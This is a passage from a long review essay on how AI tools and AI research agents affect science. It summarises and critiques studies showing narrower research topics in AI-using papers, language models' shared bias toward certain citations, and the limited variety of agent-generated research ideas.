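Across 9,060 simulations, random choice produced the theories that best described the world as a whole, and seeking confirmation produced the worst. But seeking confirmation did best when the researchers tested theories only on the data the simulated scientists had collected, because those who sought confirmation had gathered observations that were easy to explain. To them, the least successful strategy would have looked like the most successful. Starting with better theories, based on up to 100 random observations per scientist, did not change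 the ranking.

This is a problem for Kuhn's defence of normal science, because a community can solve its chosen puzzles well while learning little about anything else. Dubova and colleagues also tested two group sizes, seven ways of sharing results and artificial worlds of differing complexity, so the finding does not depend on a single setting.

The result depends on some assumptions that Dubova and colleagues did not vary. In their simulation, every experiment costs the same and yields a usable observation, whereas in practice someone who tests random pairs of drugs will mostly find nothing. The simulation also scores each scientist's theory against the whole world, so specialising earns no credit. Real scientists can choose at random only among variables that someone has thought to measure. Dubova and colleagues therefore do not tell individual scientists to abandon theory-led experiments.

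In their simulations, groups whose members held more varied theories also made larger errors, which seems to conflict with Kitcher's and Zollman's arguments for diversity. The researchers caution that their model omits features of those earlier models, so the result does not refute them. Varied and representative data helped the groups, but disagreement in itself did not. A laboratory could apply this finding by running a few randomly chosen experiments and checking whether its theory predicts their results as well as it predicts those of the experiments it chose itself.

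## What AI tools have done to the range of research topics

Scientists who use AI may favour topics where data are already plentiful, because most AI tools work best there. The simulated scientists showed a similar preference when they sought out observations that were easy to explain.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether research that uses AI covers a narrower range of topics, using 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them. James Evans, a co-author, also worked on the studies of chemical links and ageing.

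To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model on papers from AI journals and conferences, then ran it on every title and abstract. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. They checked it against experts' labels for 1,320 papers, and its F1-score was 0.875. This score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged papers that use AI) and recall (the share of papers using AI that the model flags), so a model with 87.5% for both would score 0.875.

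The model may be less precise across the whole literature than in the test. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten that use AI, so the test sample probably had a larger share, which makes false alarms look rarer. But papers wrongly labeled as using AI would tend to make the AI group look more like other papers, so these errors would probably hide a difference in range rather than create one.

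### What scientists gain from using AI

Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive almost five times as many citations. In physics, they average 183 citations a year against 51, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Junior scientists who use AI also lead their first project 1.37 years sooner, after 7.33 years instead of 8.70. (Hao and colleagues treat the last author of a paper as the project's leader.)

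Much of the gap in output probably reflects who uses AI. In the career analysis, a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing a single AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, someone with ten papers would have a 7% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 53% for someone with 100 papers.

In a fairer comparison, reported in the preprint's supplementary notes, the researchers matched 11,019 scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24% more citations a year and publishing 10% more papers. These gains are much smaller and could still partly reflect differences in ambition or resources. But AI papers receive about twice as many citations a year as other papers, so a scientist who wants citations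 has a good reason to look for a project that can use AI.

### How much narrower AI research is

Hao and colleagues used the embedding of each paper's title and abstract as its position on a map of topics. They measured the "knowledge extent" of a group of papers as the distance from the group's average position to the furthest paper. In each field, they compared 1,000 random papers that used AI with 1,000 that did not, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the papers that used AI. These papers had a smaller extent in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

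Because the measure depends on the furthest paper, a single outlier can change it greatly. Suppose five papers lie along a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Their centre is at 4 and their extent is 6. If the last paper were at 5 instead of 10, the centre would be at 3 and the extent would be 2. However, AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which reflects how evenly papers spread across the map, so outliers probably don't explain the whole result.

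The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a decline over time. The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" goes further than this comparison allows. If a field's ordinary papers have an extent of 100 and its AI papers 95, adding the AI papers does not make the field narrower. The field narrows only if scientists take up AI projects in place of more unusual ones. Some probably do, since their time is limited, but the study did not measure how many.

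The result could also depend on the embedding. Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis with fewer dimensions and a different formula for distance, and the results held. But these checks all start from the same embeddings, which come from the titles and abstracts that the researchers also used to identify AI papers. Two papers that mention neural networks may look similar even if one is about skin cancer and the other about asteroids. Removing the names of methods from the abstracts before comparing them would be a useful test.

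Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (*When AI Meets Science*, 2026) found a similar pattern by counting topics instead of measuring distances between embeddings. They searched a collection of 227 million works and used a language model to separate research that applied AI from research that only discussed it. Research that applied AI was more concentrated in a few topics. This makes it less likely that the narrowing is a quirk of one embedding, although the database also assigns topics from the wording of titles and abstracts.

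AI papers can be similar to one another even if each is unusual. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, rated the creativity of more than a million publications by combining novelty with citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. If 100 biologists apply the same kind of neural network to 100 different tissues, each may be the first to do so, but their papers will still have a lot in common.

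Researchers might also cluster around any new method at first, because they begin with the problems that suit it best. The narrowing still appears in papers published since 2023, decades after scientists began using machine learning, which weakens this explanation. But the methods keep changing, so many of these papers may still use new ones. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology, another field that started small and became fashionable, and found that nanotechnology papers eventually lost their citation advantage while AI papers kept theirs. They didn't compare the range of topics, however. Comparing the knowledge extent of AI papers with that of early papers on other new methods would help test this explanation.

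### Whether AI papers build on one another

Hao and colleagues also found 22% less "follow-on engagement" around AI papers. They took the papers that cite a given work and calculated what share of the possible citations among them exist. For example, ten papers that cite the same work form 45 pairs, so if one paper cites the other in five of those pairs, engagement is 11%. The researchers think low engagement means that AI papers form "lonely crowds", in which scientists gather around a popular topic without building on each other's work, and so duplicate it more often.

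A more innocent explanation is that a geologist and a dermatologist, for example, may cite the same paper on image recognition but have no reason to cite each other. The study gives this some support, because the papers that cite an AI paper range 3.46% more widely than those that cite other papers.

The evidence of duplication is also weak. Among papers that cite the same work, the closest pair that do not cite each other are 77% closer together than the closest pair that do. But the sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them, so the closest pair overall was likely to be one of those.

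### Why AI research gathers where data are plentiful

Hao and colleagues think research that uses AI is narrower mainly because AI is most useful where scientists already have plenty of data. They estimated the amount of data in each topic by counting words such as "data" and "dataset" in titles and abstracts. Topics where these words were more common tended to have a higher share of papers using AI. The correlation rose from 0.24 in the machine learning era (1980 to 2014) to 0.36 in the deep learning era (2015 to 2022) and 0.43 since then.

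They also tested other explanations. A topic's share of AI papers had almost no correlation (below 0.1 in size) with the citations or disruption scores of its other papers, or with funders' tendency to support AI research in that topic. Scientists therefore don't seem to be using AI mainly in topics that were already influential or where funders favoured it. They also argue that AI does not simply suit certain topics, because papers that don't use AI cite AI papers more often than other AI papers do. This is weak evidence, since more than 99% of papers don't use AI.

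Data may explain part of the narrowing, but not all of it. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between topics. Counting words is also a crude way to measure how much data a topic has, and AI papers may raise the count because they often describe the datasets they use. When the researchers compared topics with similar amounts of data, AI papers still covered a narrower range. Something else must also contribute, such as shared methods, imitation or the similar wording of AI papers.

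Choosing a topic with plenty of data is often sensible, just as it is for a biologist to choose a gene with a counterpart in mice. But science suffers if important questions go unanswered because nobody has collected the data. Hao and colleagues worry about questions on the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce. They recommend developing AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data, not just analyse what they have. AI can also draw scientists towards neglected subjects by supplying information they lacked, as AlphaFold did for little-studied proteins.

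### After language models spread

Most of this evidence concerns AI as a tool for analysing data. Only about 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers date from 2023 or later, and the most common methods across the whole period include image-recognition networks and principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data. The researchers acknowledge that they miss AI use a paper does not mention, which would include asking a chatbot for a research question. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when language models propose the questions.

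AI's effect on the choice of research topics may also depend on how capable it is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists do more incremental research. In these models, scientists pursue more novel research only when AI is good enough to help them further from what they know.

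Language models seem to help scientists write more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They looked for abstracts with signs of AI writing, then compared how authors' output changed after their first such abstract with the output of similar authors whose abstracts showed no signs. Output rose by 36% in an archive mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% in one for biology, and by 60% in one for the social sciences and humanities. These figures may be too high, because authors are more likely to submit a paper with signs of AI writing when they are already publishing a lot.

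After the same authors began using language models, they were 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and no more highly cited than before. Reading more widely might help scientists find unusual questions, though the study did not measure the range of topics they chose. It also found that complex writing had become a misleading sign of quality in AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will rely more on authors' reputations. This would strengthen the Matthew effect, the tendency of already recognised work to attract further recognition.

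Studies that measure the range of topics disagree. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, most of them biomedical. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. Papers also became less concentrated across more than 3,000 topics, so scientists were not all moving into the same few fields.

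Language models may not have caused the increase. The scientists whose papers showed the most signs of AI writing were already more adventurous before 2023, although the gap widened afterward. The researchers also included only scientists with at least three papers from 2023 to 2025, which could make those years look unusually productive and varied. They report that the increase remains after adjusting for the number of papers.

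In Zheng and colleagues' data, scientists from non-English-speaking low- and middle-income countries moved furthest from their own earlier work. But *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* found that novelty fell after 2022 among authors at institutions in countries where English is not dominant, relative to other authors. The studies cover different fields, but the findings could both be right even within one field, because a researcher who leaves an unusual speciality for a crowded topic moves away from their own earlier work and closer to everyone else's.

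In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of random pairs of papers from a collection of 2.5 million and found little change in most fields. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, well before ChatGPT. Health and life science papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but most of the change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as those in licences and statements of authors' contributions.

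However, comparing random pairs of papers is a poor way to detect crowding. If 10% of a field's papers moved into one fashionable topic, both papers would be on that topic in only 1% of random pairs, so the average across pairs would hardly change. The study gives good reason to doubt that language models have transformed the range of topics, but it can't rule out crowding into a new fashionable topic.

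Grant proposals show what scientists plan to study. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed grants from the US National Science Foundation and NIH, along with confidential proposals from two universities. Abstracts with more signs of AI writing were more similar to work that the same agency had funded the year before. Among funded grants, moving from low to high AI use lowered a project's rank for distinctiveness by about five percentile points at the National Science Foundation and four at NIH. The analysis compared grants from the same investigator, so the difference isn't simply due to conventional scientists using more AI.

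To check whether AI had simply made the writing more uniform, the researchers also had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The abstracts stayed about as distinctive as before, which suggests that the ideas themselves had become more conventional. However, a model may have more influence when it helps to draft a proposal from scratch, and scientists might use AI more often for routine proposals. NIH proposals with high AI use were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use, so applicants had little reason to avoid it.

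## Which papers language models choose to cite

Language models could make grant proposals more conventional by leading scientists to the same papers. Many scientists now ask models to suggest references or draft literature reviews, and what scientists read affects which problems they notice. Human authors already favour work that others have cited, a form of the Matthew effect, so researchers have tested whether models strengthen this preference.

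### Recalling references from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from papers at four AI conferences and asked models to suggest the missing works. The models could not search, so they relied on their training. GPT-4's training had ended before the papers appeared, so it could not have memorised their reference lists. Its suggestions resembled the original references in many ways but had been cited more often. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same bias.

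Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, extended the test to 10,000 journal papers from many fields, published between 1999 and 2021. They gave GPT-4o each paper's abstract and publication details and asked for as many references as the paper contained, 274,951 in total. Fewer than half of its suggestions matched a real publication. Of those that did, about 90% were in the most-cited tenth of papers from their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%. The share in the top 1% was over twice as high as among the papers' own references.

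Part of this gap could arise because GPT-4o recalls the details of famous papers more accurately. The researchers therefore ran a stricter comparison. If GPT-4o produced eight real references for a paper with 20, they compared those eight with the paper's eight most-cited references. GPT-4o's references still had more citations in most fields, but the difference was not statistically significant in medicine, geology, geography, history or philosophy. Comparing against only the most-cited references is a demanding test, but medicine is one of the largest fields in the sample, so better recall of famous papers may explain a good deal of the original gap.

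GPT-4o also had the benefit of hindsight. An author writing in 2005 could not know which recent papers would become famous, but GPT-4o was trained almost two decades later. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, avoided this problem by using 1,746 papers on language processing that appeared after their six models had finished training. The models' references had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers' own references, and the ratio for GPT-5.1 was 3.6.

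GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 have been superseded, but newer models show little sign of being less biased toward highly cited papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, the real references from two small GPT-5 models had a median of more than 1,000 citations, the highest in the group. The audit compares this with medians of 50 to 100 for whole fields, which exaggerates the bias, since human authors also cite well-known papers more than typical ones. The two models with the lowest medians also invented references most often. Models that invent fewer references may do so partly by citing mostly papers they can recall reliably. If so, more accurate recall could come with a narrower choice of papers.

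In some respects the models cite more widely than people do. Liu and colleagues found that they cited authors further from the writer's collaborators, and Algaba and colleagues found fewer self-citations. But the models were less critical. About 19% of the human citations disputed a work or contrasted it with the author's own, compared with 11 to 17% of the models'. When human authors criticise, they tend to cite newer and less famous papers, so a literature review that avoids criticism may also leave out recent challenges to established ideas. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier research in which models favoured incremental work over highly disruptive work in their recommendations.

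### Choosing from the same thirty papers

When a model cites from memory, its preferences are hard to separate from its recall. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the need for memory in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* by supplying the papers. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which means training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had 50 to 500 citations, so none was obscure or a classic.

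Each of 120 prompts showed a model 30 of these papers, picked at random, and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, assigned years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts. A model therefore couldn't favour a paper because of information about its status in the prompt.

The researchers then estimated how concentrated the citations would be by chance. For each prompt, they drew as many papers at random from the same 30 as the model had cited, and repeated this 150 times. With about 1,200 citations in total, the average paper gets ten, but the twelve most-cited papers in the random draws got nearly 16 each, or 15.6% of the total. The twelve papers each model cited most got between 23.3% and 30.2%, or about 23 to 30 citations each. Since the average paper appeared only about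 30 times, the models at the top of this range must have cited those twelve papers in most of the prompts where they appeared.

| Selector | Share of citations to the top twelve papers | Papers never cited (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
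| Random choice | 15.6% | 0 |

The papers that a model never cited are even harder to explain by chance. If a paper appears 30 times and has a one-in-three chance of being cited each time, it will go uncited only about once in 190,000 cases. Yet each of the eleven models left at least two papers uncited, and one left 20 uncited.

The smallest and oldest models were closest to random choice, but among the others, how much a model concentrated its citations had no clear relationship with its ability. For example, GPT-5 mini concentrated its citations slightly more than GPT-5. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made all eleven models, have since released stronger ones, and it is hard to predict from these results how those would behave.

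In pilot runs without the ten-citation limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. Real reviews have limited space too, but a model asked for a long reference list would probably concentrate its citations less than these figures suggest.

### Why mixing models helps so little

If models from different companies tended to cite different papers, scientists could get a varied set of references by using several models. Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether they do by calculating how much more or less often each model cited each paper than chance would predict, then comparing the results across models.

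The eleven models had very similar preferences. The average correlation between two models was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. One common pattern of favoured and neglected papers accounted for 68 to 73% of the variation across the models. The correlation was only slightly higher for two models from the same company (about 0.8) than for two from different companies (about 0.7). All eleven ignored the same 19% of the papers they were shown, compared with about 1% expected if they had chosen independently. No model saw what another had chosen, so this isn't an informational cascade.

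The researchers measured the effect of mixing by counting how many papers two reference lists share. Two random lists of ten from this collection share about 0.8 papers on average, while two lists from the same model share about 1.3, or 0.5 more.

A simple calculation shows why mixing removes so little of this excess. Suppose all the models' preferences are equally strong, and count the excess between two lists from the same model as 1. If preferences have a correlation of 0.7 across models, the excess between lists from two different models is 0.7. In an even mix of eleven models, two lists come from the same model one time in eleven, so the average excess is

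1/11 × 1 + 10/11 × 0.7 ≈ 0.73

In the experiment, an even mix of models kept 72% of the excess, compared with the 9% that would have remained if their preferences had been unrelated. Adding more models of the same kind would barely reduce the excess further, since even an unlimited number would leave 70%.

The best mix the researchers found kept about 55% of the excess. They chose it using half the prompts and tested it on the other half, to avoid overstating its performance. It used only three of the eleven models, those with the weakest preferences. The best single model kept 60%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the models with the strongest preferences, and very little came from using a variety of models.

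### What the shared preference reflects

The models shared a tendency to cite papers about the core methods of distillation and neglect papers about applications. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the papers they favoured most, and a paper about detecting objects in three dimensions was among those they most neglected. The experiment doesn't prove that the models favour popular papers, because they could not see citation counts.

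Some of this may be good judgement. The prompts gave the topic as "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", and a paper on general methods is arguably more useful for a short review of that topic than one on a particular application. But a scientist who relied on such reviews might rarely come across papers on applications.

Further tests confirmed that content was responsible. When the researchers moved the titles and abstracts to different records, leaving the invented names and list positions in place, GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the text. The preferences also stayed the same when the researchers completely reworded the text. Content accounted for about 90% of the variation in those preferences. About 5% came from the invented details, mainly the authors' surnames, and the remaining 5% or so was noise.

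These tests can't rule out that the models learned which papers are popular, because a model may recognise a well-known paper from its ideas even when they are reworded. All 120 papers were public, and the models may have seen many discussions of them in training. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models absorbed a consensus about these papers or use similar criteria for what makes a paper citable.

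In a later part of the experiment, the researchers added papers written by the models, which could not have had any reputation in the training data. Citation rates had a correlation across models of 0.68 for the real papers but only 0.20 for the AI-written ones. This gap would be expected if training had given the models the same preferences among the real papers. However, each run seems to have added only that model's own papers, so the models were probably not choosing among the same AI-written texts. A better test would give every model the same real papers, all published after its training ended.

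### Whether experts would choose differently

The researchers gave 53 of the prompts to eight people who knew the field, and their choices looked random. The experts' twelve most-chosen papers received 18.9% of selections, against 18.7% expected by chance. On the same prompts, the papers the models chose most often received 24.5 to 31.9%. The experts' choices therefore don't support reading the models' shared preference as a sound judgement of relevance.

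The experts only had to pick papers, while the models had to write a review. But when the researchers asked the models only to list the papers they would cite, the concentration remained, at 22.9 to 34.5%.

A bigger weakness is that one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison is mostly between eleven models and one person. The other seven experts completed only 12 prompts between them, and the average paper appeared three times in those 12, far too few to reveal a preference. The researchers estimate that any preference the experts had was at most about 7.5% as strong as the average model's, but they note that this applies to the experts as a group, not to each one.

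It is also strange that an expert would have no lasting preference among 120 papers. Perhaps this person chose papers that fitted together well in each review, and those choices looked random across many prompts. A tired or hurried person might also pick almost arbitrarily. In either case, random choice is a poor standard for good citing. The experiment gives good evidence that the models agree with one another, but only weak evidence that experts would disagree with them, and it doesn't show that the models' reviews were worse. To test that, several experts would need to work through the same prompts on a range of topics, and other experts to judge the reviews without knowing who had chosen the references.

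### How biased citing could reinforce itself

Small biases in what models suggest could build up. If a model suggests papers that are already prominent and authors cite them, those papers could rank higher in search results and appear more often in the text used to train the next models, which would then be more likely to suggest them. Scientists who mostly read these papers may then choose problems close to the ones those papers study.

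An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose two equally good papers share 100 new citations a year, and paper A starts with 60 citations to paper B's 40. If new citations are proportional to existing ones, A's share stays at 60%. But if they are proportional to the square of existing ones, A gets 69 of the first 100. In the fifth year it gets 90 of the 100 new citations, which brings its share of all citations to 78%.

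Only the first step of this loop has good evidence. None of these experiments measured how often authors accept a model's suggestions, and authors may reject many of them. Kusumegi and colleagues followed real preprints until mid-2024 and found that after scientists began using language models, the work they cited was no more highly cited than before. This is a good reason to doubt that the loop was already strong by then, although many of those scientists may have used models only to polish their prose. Nobody in these studies trained a new model on the resulting literature to see whether its bias had grown.

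Alemohammad and colleagues simulated a literature that fills up with AI-written papers. Over twelve rounds, eight models chose papers to cite from a collection that grew from 120 papers to 1,440 as each model added its own. The chance that a model cited a real paper when it saw one rose from 33% to 63% on average, while random choice would have kept it at about 32%. But real papers had become so rare that their share of all citations still fell to 15.6%.

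This is partly because each real paper competed with fewer other real papers. In the model with the strongest effect, each additional real paper among the 30 lowered another real paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. The AI-written papers may also have been worse, which would be a good reason to cite them less. Being cited never made a paper more likely to appear in a later prompt, so this wasn't the feedback loop that people worry about.

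### Possible remedies

Better search tools and hidden citation counts might reduce other biases, but the experiment suggests they would not stop models from concentrating their citations, at least for this set of papers. The models' citations were concentrated even though every paper had an equal chance of appearing and the models saw no genuine signs of status. Removing the limit on citations eliminated the concentration in the pilot runs, but a review that cites most of what the model has read gives readers little help in deciding what to read.

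The researchers suggest showing models more of the papers they tend to neglect, but nobody has yet tested the idea in this setting. Another option is to have a model judge only whether each paper is relevant, and then choose at random among the relevant ones. Random selection could leave out an essential paper, so a literature tool might reserve a few places for the model's top choices and fill the rest at random.

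## How varied the research ideas of AI agents are

Language models that favour the same papers may also favour the same research ideas. In programs called AI research agents, a model can search the literature, propose an idea, criticise and revise it, and sometimes carry it out. An agent can produce thousands of ideas cheaply, so it could explore a field more widely than its scientists do, but only if the ideas differ from one another.

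For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas from AI agents to find out whether the agents narrow the range of research. They identified 155 research areas in 12 fields, including pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power. In each run, an agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025 and was asked to propose one research idea. The researchers paired five language models with five agent programs. The simplest program prompted the model once for an idea. The other four could look up more papers and refined their ideas through self-criticism, staged planning, a dialogue between a simulated postdoc and PhD student, or a tournament of competing hypotheses. All five programs prompted the model for novelty, one with the instruction to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

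### Four comparisons with human papers

Tang and Yang had a model summarise the research question and method of every idea and paper, then compared the embeddings of these summaries. They also compared keywords and citations. The AI ideas scored lower than human papers on all four measures.

| Measure | How it works | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Average embedding distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
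| Distance from the starting papers | Embedding distance from the centre of the five papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next year's topics | Share of the following year's most common keywords that appear | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Estimated impact | Citations, relative to papers from the same area and year | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers used to measure breadth are the starting papers. The other measures use follow-on papers, which are later papers that cite at least one of the five starting papers.

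The keyword measure uses the most common tenth of the keywords in a field's papers from the following year. The impact measure is less direct, because an idea that nobody has carried out has no citations. It averages the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to the idea, on a logarithmic scale where zero is the average for papers from the same area and year. Both groups scored above that average. Tang and Yang describe the AI score as 21% lower than the human one, but on a natural logarithmic scale a difference of 0.105 means only about 10% fewer citations.

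The AI ideas were less varied than the human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, they were about as varied and had about the same estimated impact, but they still stayed closer to the starting papers and covered fewer of the next year's keywords. Ideas from GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the study, also had about the same estimated impact as human papers (0.472 against 0.464), but they were the least varied of any model's, with a breadth of 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers.

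### How fair the comparisons are

The breadth result is the most convincing of the four, because the agents' ideas and the human papers come from the same research areas and a second measure of spread gave the same result. Combining ideas from different agent programs would increase the variety only a little, since two ideas from different programs were 0.572 apart on average, closer than two human papers.

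However, some of the narrowness may come from the task. An idea that draws on five papers may fall between them, and such midpoints are closer together than the papers themselves. Developers also built some of the programs for AI research. The prompt for one of these, Agent Laboratory, included a question about which machine learning models to use, even when the starting papers were about sociology. Its ideas were the most alike of any program's and the furthest from the starting papers, as expected if it added machine learning to every topic.

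The distance measure is much less fair to the agents. They had to base each idea on all five starting papers, while a human paper had to cite only one, perhaps just for a statistical method. Suppose any two of the starting papers have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A human paper with a similarity of 0.8 to one of them and 0.5 to the rest would be 0.32 from the centre of the five. An AI idea with a similarity of 0.65 to all five would be only 0.21 from the centre, even though it is less similar to any single starting paper than the human paper is to its closest one. A better test would compare the agents' ideas with ideas that scientists write from the same five papers.

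A set of ideas would score well on the keyword measure if they all concerned next year's fashionable topics, and badly if they concerned neglected ones. The agents' low score is therefore not evidence of herding, and could even be a sign of independence. The score also depends on the number of ideas. GPT-5.4's ideas covered only 7.3% of the keywords, but there were far fewer ideas, and the human papers in that comparison covered only 14.2%.

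The impact estimate is weak too. When Tang and Yang tested the method on human papers, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' actual citations. At that level, it would pick the more cited of two random papers only about 55% of the time. The AI ideas were also scored by the citations of similar papers, while the human papers were scored by their own citations, so the two scores are not directly comparable. And the overall AI score of 0.387 is lower than the scores of all five programs, which ranged from 0.411 to 0.427, so the true gap may be smaller than the table shows.

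Four of the five models were also small and open, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. GPT-5.4's ideas were less varied than those of any of the four, so the results give no sign that stronger models have more varied ideas. But the researchers could afford only 2,400 runs with GPT-5.4, all based on papers from 2022.

### Old questions and new methods

Tang and Yang also had a model check whether each idea's question or method already appeared in the five starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a new question, while 90.4% had a new method. For example, when the starting papers were about how AI systems learn from distant parts of a network, all five programs suggested another technique for this. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

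The labelling of 10.5% of the ideas as posing a new question fits the view that agents elaborate on other people's agendas, but that share may not be low. Tang and Yang did not classify the human follow-on papers in the same way, and Kuhn would expect most of those to keep an existing question too. The labels are also uncertain, because three models that checked whether the questions were new failed to agree on 26% of the ideas, more than twice the share labelled as posing a new question.

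Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, made a better-matched comparison using 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked each model for a new idea. The models therefore had some of the same literature as the human authors, but not their failed experiments or conversations with colleagues.

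The models relied heavily on ideas that connect or combine existing work. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of their ideas started from a need to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. In 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas, the main contribution was to combine or unify existing approaches, compared with 5.1% of the human ideas. Human authors more often made a local change, such as replacing a faulty component or separating two mechanisms that others had treated as one.

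The models' preference for connecting ideas persisted when Chen and colleagues reworded the instructions, which may have encouraged it by telling the models to look for gaps across the papers. Giving models more time to reason strengthened the preference in both models tested, raising the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% in one and from 52% to 59% in the other. Better-developed ideas were not necessarily more varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were slightly more specific than the human ones on average but covered a narrower range of types.

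An agent that always proposes combining two things is following a single recipe, but it could still score very well on measures of novelty that count new combinations.

### Newer models and assigned topics

The newest test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published between January and August 2026.

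Agents that could pick their own topics kept choosing the same few. In the area of automated research, 1,136 proposals from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36 kinds of task, while the same number of human papers covered 200. When the researchers assigned topics and let the agents read one another's proposals, the proposals covered 192 kinds of task. They also paired tasks with methods in more ways than the human papers did (3,441 against 2,871). How narrow an agent's ideas are therefore depends a great deal on how people use it. But the researchers assigned topics according to how often each appeared in the existing literature, so human scientists had in effect supplied much of the variety.

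When the agents were assigned topics, the ideas themselves also became much more varied. In machine learning systems, one model's diversity score rose from 48.6 to 84.6, almost matching the human papers' 85.0. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because it uses 300 proposals and 5,188 papers, and an idea in a larger collection is more likely to closely resemble another.

The proposals rarely resembled what people later published. On average, they matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. They matched more closely on problems than on approaches to solving them, which is consistent with Tang and Yang's finding about old questions and new methods. Like the keyword measure, though, this score is higher for ideas that other people also had. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from human reviewers.

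An idea that no human paper shares could be a neglected opportunity or a poor idea, and reviewers' ratings help to distinguish the two. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. They gave proposals with no human counterpart an average of 46.6 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for proposals that had one and 70.7 for the human papers. In this sample, the agents' ideas that departed from human research mostly look weaker. But the gap may be exaggerated, because the reviewers guessed that the AI proposals were AI-written 86% of the time, which could have affected their scores, and because the human ideas came from finished papers, which leave out many failures.

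None of the six models was among the leading models. Chen and colleagues tested some stronger ones, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how varied the best current models' research ideas are, particularly when nobody assigns them a topic.

### Whether the ideas that AI misses are good ones

A narrow range of ideas would do little harm if it left out only bad ones. The best evidence on whether it does comes from tasks that are mostly not scientific.

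In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) did a small meta-analysis of five datasets from four studies, including their own. The tasks included inventing products for college students, finding business ideas that reduce waste, and thinking of unusual uses for objects. In all five datasets, ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 were more alike than human ideas. Their cosine similarity was 0.09 higher on average, but the difference varied widely between tasks. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found that the ideas of people who worked with AI were also less diverse, by almost 0.9 standard deviations, but it combined only six results.

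More recent models narrowed the gap in the product task, but not reliably. People scored 0.773 for diversity, compared with 0.585 for the original GPT-4 and 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo. The newer o3-mini scored only 0.495, partly because it repeatedly proposed desk organisers.

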